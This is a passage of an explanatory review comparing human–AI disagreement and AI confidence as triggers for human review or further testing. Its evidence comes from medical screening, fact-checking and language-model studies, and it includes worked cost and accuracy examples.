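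Whether to test everyone in a disputed group depends on how common the disease is in that group. Suppose a test detects 90% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy women. The table applies these rates to three groups, using the cancers the programmes confirmed.

| Disputed group | Known chance of cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 tests | False alarms per 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
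| Germany, only the radiologist suspicious | 0.25% | 2 | 100 |
| Scotland, only the AI suspicious | 0.8% | 7 | 99 |
| Germany, radiologist shown a warning | 9.1% | 82 | 91 |

The true chances of cancer are probably somewhat higher, since most of these women had no further tests. Even so, testing everyone in the first two groups would produce many false alarms for each cancer, so a quick review first makes more sense there. The Scottish reviewers ruled out 96% of the AI's flags, usually in under a minute, and one in five of the women they recalled had cancer. Testing everyone in the third group is easier to justify, because about one woman in 11 has cancer and reviewers may dismiss some who do.

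### CT scans for disputed rib fractures

Rib fractures are easy to miss on an X-ray because other bones and organs can hide them. A computed tomography (CT) scan, which combines X-rays taken from many angles into a detailed image, shows them much better. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, used CT to check some disputes at a Taipei emergency department. Over three months, their AI analysed 23,251 chest X-ray examinations, with its results hidden from doctors. It flagged 1,357 examinations where the radiologist's report mentioned no rib fracture.

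The researchers selected 11 of these disputes in which the patient also had a chest CT scan during the same visit. The scans confirmed a fracture in seven. In the other four, the AI had mistaken the edge of a shoulder blade, a bra clasp, a marker on a chest tube and image noise for fractures. Emergency doctors had missed six of the seven fractures, so another opinion on the X-ray might not have helped. The other fracture had been found by the emergency doctor with a bedside ultrasound.

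The scans settled these disputes, but they don't show that the AI is right in seven of every 11 disputes. The researchers chose the cases as illustrations, and patients who need a CT scan are more likely to have serious injuries. Scanning all 1,357 disputed cases would have meant about 15 extra CT scans a day. Each scan exposes the patient to radiation and takes up a machine that others may need more urgently. If a doctor would give the same care whether or not a fracture was confirmed, the scan would settle the dispute without helping the patient. Bedside ultrasound avoids the radiation and could be a better first test for patients whose treatment might change.

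### What cardiologists say they would do

Doctors often prefer a further test when they disagree with an AI. Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, asked 61 British consultant cardiologists how they would respond if an AI contradicted their diagnosis of coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. The most common answer was to order more tests, whether the cardiologist or the AI had diagnosed the disease. Others said they would consult a colleague or recheck the patient's records, and a few would do nothing.

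On average, the cardiologists said they would have to be 69% sure of their own diagnosis to ignore an AI that found no disease, and 65% sure to ignore one that found disease when they did not. Taken literally, this means some would take no action despite believing there was a 35% chance of disease. But they may not have meant their answers as exact probabilities, and what doctors say in a survey can differ from what they do with a patient.

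The same paper examines real disagreements in PROTEUS, a trial of an AI that reads stress echocardiograms, which are ultrasound images of the heart at rest and under stress. Of 854 patients, the AI and the clinician agreed about 512 and disagreed about 113. The AI rejected the images of another 222 as too poor to interpret.

| | AI: high risk | AI: low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician finds signs of disease | 38 | 77 |
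| Clinician finds none | 36 | 474 |

Some of these disputes may not have involved an error. The AI checked for arteries narrowed by at least 70%, while the clinicians checked for parts of the heart wall that moved abnormally under stress. A patient could have abnormal movement with less severe narrowing, in which case both answers would be right. Disputes were more common among patients with diabetes, high blood pressure or known heart disease. The AI was given only the images, so reading the patient's history might explain a dispute more cheaply than another scan.

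The analysis has no reference standard, so it cannot show how many of the 36 patients whom only the AI rated high risk had the disease. Further tests would have helped any who did and needlessly worried the others. Several cardiologists in the survey were concerned that following the AI in such cases could lead to side effects from unnecessary treatment.

### The cost and harm of needless tests

Mahdavi and colleagues estimate the cost of tests that an AI prompts without good reason. British hospitals perform about 61,000 stress echocardiograms a year. If false positives rose by one percentage point, about 610 more people would have unnecessary investigations, costing roughly £1.4 million in total, or £2,300 each. The team also cites costs of about £4,200 for a patient whose disease doctors miss and £2,300 for one they diagnose correctly, so finding a missed case saves about £1,900.

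Let *p* be the share of the tested patients who have the disease. If the tests find all of them, escalation saves money when:

*p* × £1,900 > (1 − *p*) × £2,300

This requires *p* to be above 55%, much higher than the rate of disease in most disputed groups. A hospital should not expect extra testing to pay for itself, but it should usually accept a lower *p* because finding heart disease early can prevent a heart attack or save a life.

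The burden on patients is harder to measure. *Artificial Intelligence Could Help Prioritize Mammograms for Faster Follow-Up* (Miglioretti, 2026) points out that a woman in the United States with an abnormal mammogram usually has to return for a separate visit. She may worry while she waits, pay more and miss work. Women in rural areas may find another visit especially difficult.

Further tests can also find a real cancer that would never have caused harm. Of the 204 cancers found after German radiologists saw a warning, 61 (30%) were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that made up 17% of cancers among women screened without the AI. In Scotland, it made up four of the 11 additional cancers (36%), compared with 22% of those that routine screening had found. A biopsy confirms that the AI was right to flag these women, but only later follow-up can show whether treating them prevented more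 serious disease.

None of these studies sent patients for a test simply because a person and an AI disagreed. In Scotland, Hungary and Germany, people first reviewed each dispute and ordered tests only if they were also suspicious. The Taipei patients had their CT scans for other reasons, and the cardiologists were only describing what they would do.

A Swedish study from 2020 came closer to testing patients directly. According to the review *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging*, Dembrower and colleagues examined the past mammograms of 547 women with breast cancer and 6,817 without it. They simulated offering extra imaging, such as MRI, to women with high AI scores whom two radiologists had cleared. The AI identified many women whose cancers later appeared between screens or at the next one. But the simulation could not show how many of those cancers an MRI scan would have found at the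 time, or how many healthy women would have needed a biopsy. A trial could measure both by randomly assigning disputed cases to arbitration or immediate testing and following all the women, including those the arbitrators cleared.

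## Disagreement and confidence compared for the same human work

A hospital has to pay someone to read a case to find out whether they disagree with the AI, but the AI's confidence score comes with its answer at no extra cost. Comparing disagreement and confidence as ways to choose cases for review by counting the errors among the chosen cases therefore leaves out most of the cost of using disagreement.

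A fair test would compare disagreement and confidence as triggers for review on the same cases, with the same reviewers and reference standard. Researchers would allow the same total human time for each, including first readings, and choose the confidence cutoff beforehand, using other cases. They would count minutes as well as cases, since people may spend longer on a dispute than on an ordinary reading.

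### A worked example with 1,000 cases

Suppose a person and an AI judge the same 1,000 cases, and each is right 90% of the time. The AI is confident about 800 cases and unsure about 200. Both are less accurate on those 200, but the AI's accuracy drops much more. Their errors are independent within each group of cases.

| | 800 confident cases | 200 low-confidence cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | 96% | 66% |
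| Person's accuracy | 92% | 82% |
| AI's errors | 32 | 68 |
| Person's errors | 64 | 36 |
| Disputed cases | 91 | 80 |
| AI's errors in disputed cases | 29 | 56 |
| Share of disputes in which the AI is right | 68% | 30% |

Among 1,000 cases in which the AI makes 100 errors, reviewing the about 170 cases where the human and the AI disagree catches 85 errors, while reviewing 200 low-confidence cases catches 68. But someone has to read all 1,000 cases to find the disagreements, so that method takes about 1,170 human readings, compared with 200 for confidence. Per 100 human readings, disagreement catches about 7 errors and confidence catches 34.

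The hospital could use the 970 readings it saves to get more opinions on the doubtful cases. The next table shows the final accuracy of several ways to use human time, assuming every reader is as accurate as the first. In the last column, readers' errors overlap, as if each later reader copied the first reader's answer on 30% of cases.

| Method | Human readings | Accuracy, people's errors independent | Accuracy, people's errors overlap |
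|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| One person decides each low-confidence case | 200 | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| A second person settles disputes among the low-confidence cases | 280 | 94.1% | 93.9% |
| Up to seven people vote on each low-confidence case | About 950 | 96.3% | 94.9% |
| One person reads every case and a second settles all disputes | 1,170 | 96.4% | 94.5% |

The last row is the hybrid confirmation tree. With a similar amount of human work, voting on the low-confidence cases is about as accurate.

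Readings of the low-confidence cases correct the most errors per reading. The first 200 readings correct a net 32 errors, or one for every six readings, and the next 80 correct nine more. Extending the tree to the confident cases takes another 891 readings and corrects 22 errors, or one for every 40 readings. That is worthwhile if correcting an error is worth more than 40 readings, as it might be for a missed cancer. If people's errors overlap, though, the same 891 readings correct only about six errors.

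Reviewing only the low-confidence cases misses the AI's 32 confident errors, so accuracy cannot exceed 96.8%, however many people vote on each case. The tree leaves 15 shared errors, plus the tiebreakers' own mistakes, but it depends less on the quality of the confidence score. If the AI were 90% accurate in both confidence groups, reviewing the 200 low-confidence cases would catch only 20 of its errors, while reviewing disagreements would still catch about 90.

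### If a person reads every case anyway

If a hospital can't skip the first human reading, both rules require the same 1,000 first readings, so only the extra reviews matter in the comparison. The hospital will also care more about the person's errors than the AI's, since the person's answer would stand without a review.

On those terms, disagreement is better. It catches 85 of the person's 100 errors with 170 reviews, while low AI confidence catches 36 with 200. The AI's confidence mostly shows which cases are hard for the AI, and in this example the person makes 64 errors on cases that are easy for it. If someone misses an obvious fracture at the end of a long shift, the AI's confidence will not drop, but its answer will contradict theirs.

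So a hospital deciding which cases to leave unread should start with the AI's confidence. If someone already reads every case, the hospital will usually learn more from disagreement between the reader and the AI.

### Evidence from fact-checking

None of the most closely related studies tested both disagreement and confidence as triggers on the same cases with equal human time. But two fact-checking studies measured how much people add to an AI that decides the cases it is confident about, which gives some idea of how disagreement would compare.

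In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people and an AI to check 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. The AI searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times. Its final answer was the most common rating, and its confidence was the share of valid ratings that matched that answer. The 475 human raters were recruited online and worked without the AI's help. About five or six people rated each sentence, and the team took their majority vote.

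| | All 1,918 sentences | 280 sentences with AI confidence of 62% or less |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | 89.3% | 71.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on sentences where the AI was unsure, so using their answers for 15% of the sentences raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. The gain may be slightly smaller on new sentences, because the team picked a cutoff that worked well on these.

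The 280 low-confidence sentences contained about 47% of the AI's errors. The paper does not report how often people and the AI disagreed, but its accuracy figures allow a rough estimate. If errors were independent within the confident and unsure groups, there would have been about 500 disagreements, containing about 77% of the AI's errors. Finding those disagreements would have taken all of the roughly 10,500 human ratings, compared with about 1,500 to rate only the low-confidence sentences. The AI would have been right in about 72% of disagreements when it was confident and 38% when it was unsure, similar to the worked example.

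For the low-confidence sentences, Jain and colleagues then showed the raters the AI's search results and selected quotations without its verdict, which raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. Even the search results stopped helping as the raters gained practice, so an organisation would have to keep checking whether such help was still useful.

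### What a person's answer adds when the AI is confident

The economists Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested more directly whether it is worth getting a human judgment on every case. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, they paid online participants to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated these estimates against the correct answers.

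The researchers first measured how often people were right after seeing each probability. People did better than the AI on statements where its estimate was between 33% and 69%, and worse on statements where it was more certain. The best design therefore let the AI decide those more certain cases and sent the rest to people, along with the AI's estimate. The researchers tested this design and several others in a second experiment, in which each participant judged 40 statements.

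| Design | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People judge every statement without the AI | 68.9% |
| People judge every statement after seeing the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people judge the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people judge the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |
| A statistical model combines the AI's estimate with a person's on every statement | 75.3% |

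The statistical model in the last row used a human judgment on every statement, yet it was only 0.4 points more accurate than the best confidence design, a difference the researchers consider negligible. It also required an average of 45 seconds of human work per statement, compared with 20 seconds for the confidence design, counting automated statements as zero.

The human judgments added so little to the model because they rarely justified overriding the AI when its confidence was high. When the AI's confidence was low, the model did no better than the people alone.

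The worked example gives the same result. With one human answer per case and no second reviewer, the best policy when the AI and the person disagree is to accept the AI's answer if its confidence is high and the person's answer otherwise. That gives an accuracy of 93.2%, which the hospital could have reached by asking the person about only the 200 low-confidence cases. The other 800 readings improve accuracy only if someone else settles the resulting disagreements, and Agarwal and colleagues did not test that.

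The participants also saw the AI's estimate before answering, so their judgments were not independent. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when its estimate was 50%. Independent judgments might have been more informative where the AI was confident. The participants were also not professional fact-checkers, and a specialist might have better grounds for contradicting a confident AI.

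The finding applies only where an organisation may let the AI decide some cases alone. It also requires a calibrated AI and assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability the AI shows them. That assumption held up fairly well, since the predictions for all five tested designs were within two points of the results.

More accurate AI leaves less for people to add. The economists estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. With web access, Sol alone was right on 86.4% of statements. The best design would still send 14% of the statements to people, but this would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. Both accuracy figures are probably too low, because the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 supposed Sol errors that the researchers checked.

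### Disagreement between AI models

An organisation could avoid the cost of the first human reading by getting the second opinion from another AI. Researchers have compared disagreement between models with a model's own uncertainty, but their experiments did not include disagreement between people and models.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one language model answer a question and measured how much the answer surprised a second model. A language model assigns a probability to each token, meaning a word or part of a word, given the text before it. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the second model assigns to the *n* tokens of the answer, then:

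surprise = exp[−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)/*n*]

The surprise is 1 if the second model gave every token a probability of 100%, and 10 if it gave each token a probability of 10%. In the paper's example, the first model answers with high confidence that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. The second model gives "1942" a low probability, which marks the answer as a likely error. The second model only has to score the answer, which takes much less computation than writing one.

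The researchers scored each signal by its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, surprise averaged 0.727, compared with 0.595 for the uncertainty in the first model's own token probabilities. On GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, the scores were 0.623 and 0.584. On TriviaQA, which consists of trivia questions, the first model's own uncertainty did better than surprise when the models had no background text.

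They also tested two signals that require more computation. One is whether the second model, answering the question separately, gives the same answer as the first model. This is the closest to comparing a doctor's independent judgment with an AI's. The other is how much the meaning of the first model's answers varies when it is asked the same question ten times. The table gives average AUCs for pairs of models whose accuracy differed by more than five points.

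| Test | First model's answers vary | Second model's surprise | Separate answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.611 | 0.749 | 0.756 |
| TriviaQA with background text | 0.747 | 0.679 | 0.782 |
| TriviaQA without background text | 0.804 | 0.761 | 0.789 |
| GSM8K | 0.728 | 0.623 | 0.898 |

On three of the four tests, comparing separate answers from two models identified the first model's errors better than its own uncertainty did. The large advantage on GSM8K is less impressive because one of the second models solved 90% of the problems, while some of the first models solved only 24% to 37%. A much more accurate second model will easily expose errors, but an organisation that had one would probably use its answers in the first place.

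Disagreement was much less useful when the two models had the same gaps in their knowledge. For one pair on TriviaQA, with accuracies only a point apart, surprise had an AUC of 0.42, which is worse than guessing. The first model's own uncertainty had an AUC of 0.847. The models in these experiments were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and today's leading models may behave differently.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined the opposite problem, agreement on wrong answers, mostly by measuring how often a model gives the same answer when asked a question repeatedly. Members of a graduate computing course collected 265,000 answers from the GPT-4.1 family of models, asking each question 50 times. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the tests. The answer was wrong in 48% of those tests.

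The Google DeepMind team used the same kind of confidence score and found it fairly well calibrated. Their AI could search the web and had training for the task, whereas GPT-4.1 often could not solve the questions it was given. An organisation therefore can't assume that a score that works on one task will work on another.

Ding also ran a small comparison between companies, using 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 both answered the same 15 questions wrong, and on 10 of those they chose the same wrong option, about twice as often as chance would predict. The result was similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 10 of 14. For the largest Claude model in the test, it was 6 of 12, which could be chance. Some of these errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Still, agreement between models from different companies is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

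Escalation, whatever triggers it, helps only if the next judge is better on the escalated cases. In the audit, passing the questions on which a smaller model was inconsistent to a larger one gave an accuracy of at most 36%, while using the mid-sized GPT-4.1 mini for every question gave 40%. The larger model was more consistent than the mid-sized one but no more accurate.

Disagreement between models may be more useful for improving written instructions than for settling single cases. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), six language models labelled 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions, using an early draft of a codebook that defined the labels. Experts then labelled some of the most disputed remarks and explained their reasons, and a language model used their answers to rewrite the codebook. Models using the new version matched the experts' labels 64.9% of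 the time, compared with 57.8% for a version that the experts had spent six months revising by hand. A few hours of expert work on disputed remarks therefore improved the labelling of later remarks. The study did not measure disagreement between people and AI.

### Predicting disputes before anyone reads the case

Another way to avoid the first reading is to train a model to predict which of the AI's answers a person would dispute. Sanchez, Alford and colleagues designed such a system for chest X-rays (*AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction*, *Cell Reports Medicine*, 2023). They used the records of 9,775 patients at a Vietnamese hospital where radiologists worked with an AI called DrAid.

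For each possible finding, such as a fracture or a collapsed lung, the system would combine the AI's answer, a forecast of whether the radiologist would disagree, and a rating of the finding's urgency.

| Forecast | What the radiologist sees |
|---|---|
| Dispute over an urgent finding | A question to answer yes or no before submitting the report |
| Dispute over a less urgent finding | An optional item near the top of the screen |
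| Agreement that the finding is present | An entry already in the report, which the radiologist can remove |
| Agreement that the finding is absent | Nothing, unless the radiologist searches for it |

The team estimated that this would reduce radiologists' work by 4.8%, even if 5% of the disputes over urgent findings went to a second reader. But they assumed that the forecasting model would predict 80% of disputes and wrongly predict a dispute in 3% of agreements. They also chose the amount of work for each step by judgment instead of timing it.

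Disputes were uncommon. The paper reports an average dispute rate of 6.5% per finding, although the rates it lists for individual findings average 5.3%. With either figure, even a 3% false-alarm rate means that more than a third of the predicted disputes would not happen. Sanchez and colleagues conclude that the design depends on reducing these false alarms.

The records have another weakness as training data, because the radiologists could see DrAid's answers and one radiologist had read more than 99% of the X-rays. A model trained on these records would learn when that radiologist tends to overrule DrAid. If the radiologist had accepted some of DrAid's mistakes, the model would learn to predict agreement on similar mistakes.

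A forecast of disagreement made before anyone looks at an X-ray can't include what a radiologist would notice on it. It can identify types of case that people and the AI have disputed before, but it lacks the independent check that makes an actual dispute informative. In this respect it is more like a confidence score than an actual disagreement.

A forecast of disagreement can also direct people to disputes that don't matter. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, studied reviews of 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. An AI scored each paper on ten aspects, such as clarity and originality. The researchers then tested rules for choosing a few aspects for a person to judge as well, to help predict the paper's average review score. One rule, "learned agreement", picked the aspects with the largest predicted gap between the AI's score and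 the person's.

Learned agreement can select the wrong question to ask people. Suppose the AI always scores clarity 0.3 higher than people do. Asking a person would add no information, since subtracting 0.3 from the AI's score gives the same answer. Now suppose the AI scores the evidence in every paper at 0.7, while people give half of the papers 0.5 and the other half 0.9. Asking a person would help here, because the AI's score doesn't distinguish papers with good evidence from the rest. Learned agreement would still select clarity, because its gap is 0.3 and the gap for evidence is only 0.2.

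The best rule in the study, under a linear model, ranks each aspect by:

value of asking = (effect on the final score)² × (variation in people's scores that the AI's scores don't explain)

With human judgments on two aspects per paper, learned agreement's predictions were 0.08 to 0.14 points further from the true average score than the best rule's, on a scale of 1 to 10. Picking aspects at random did about as badly. With three aspects, the best rule was almost as accurate as using human judgments on all ten, but it chose evidence, originality and significance for every paper, so a fixed list would have done just as well.

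A language model derived the human scores from old reviews, so the exact figures may not hold for live reviewers. The rule also chose among aspects of a paper rather than whole cases. Its lesson still applies in a hospital, where an AI and a radiologist may often disagree about the size of a harmless nodule. A system that predicts disagreement would keep sending those nodules for review unless it also accounted for whether the answer could change the patient's treatment.

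### Rules that use both signals

When a person and an AI disagree, the AI's confidence helps a hospital decide whom to believe and which disputes to review first. Sanchez and colleagues, for example, describe a system that would request a second opinion when the radiologist contradicts the AI about an urgent finding and a separate model rates the AI's answer as trustworthy. The second reader would answer a plain question, such as whether the patient has a collapsed lung, without seeing the radiologist's or the AI's answer.

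The worked example gives some support for reviewing confident disputes first. Suppose the hospital by default believes the AI when the AI is confident and the person when it is not. Sending the 91 confident disputes to a second person would correct a net 22 errors, while sending the 80 low-confidence disputes would correct nine. But if people's errors overlap, those figures fall to about six for the confident disputes and seven for the low-confidence ones, and there is no longer a reason to favour the confident disputes. A hospital would therefore have to find out how often its second readers repeat the first reader's mistakes.

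German breast screening already combines disagreement and confidence, since its software contradicts a radiologist only when the AI is highly confident. Cancer was far more common when only the AI flagged a mammogram as suspicious than when only the radiologist did, so it matters which of them flagged it as well as how confident the AI was.

A hospital can also apply the signals in sequence, confidence first and then disagreement. This is the 280-reading method in the worked example, in which one person reads the low-confidence cases and a second settles any disputes among them. Gorbett and Jana cite a similar method for language models, by Xue and colleagues, which consults a second model only when the first is uncertain. Both methods save work, but neither checks for errors the AI makes with high confidence.

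Disagreement could help the hospital monitor those errors without having a person read every case. Suppose people read a random sample of 1,000 confident cases without seeing the AI's answers. At the accuracies in the worked example, they would disagree with the AI on about 114. If a new scanner doubled the AI's rate of confident errors from 4% to 8%, that number would rise to about 147. The hospital could notice the rise within weeks, long before it knew which patients had been ill. It could then send more of the AI's confident cases to people while it looked for the cause.
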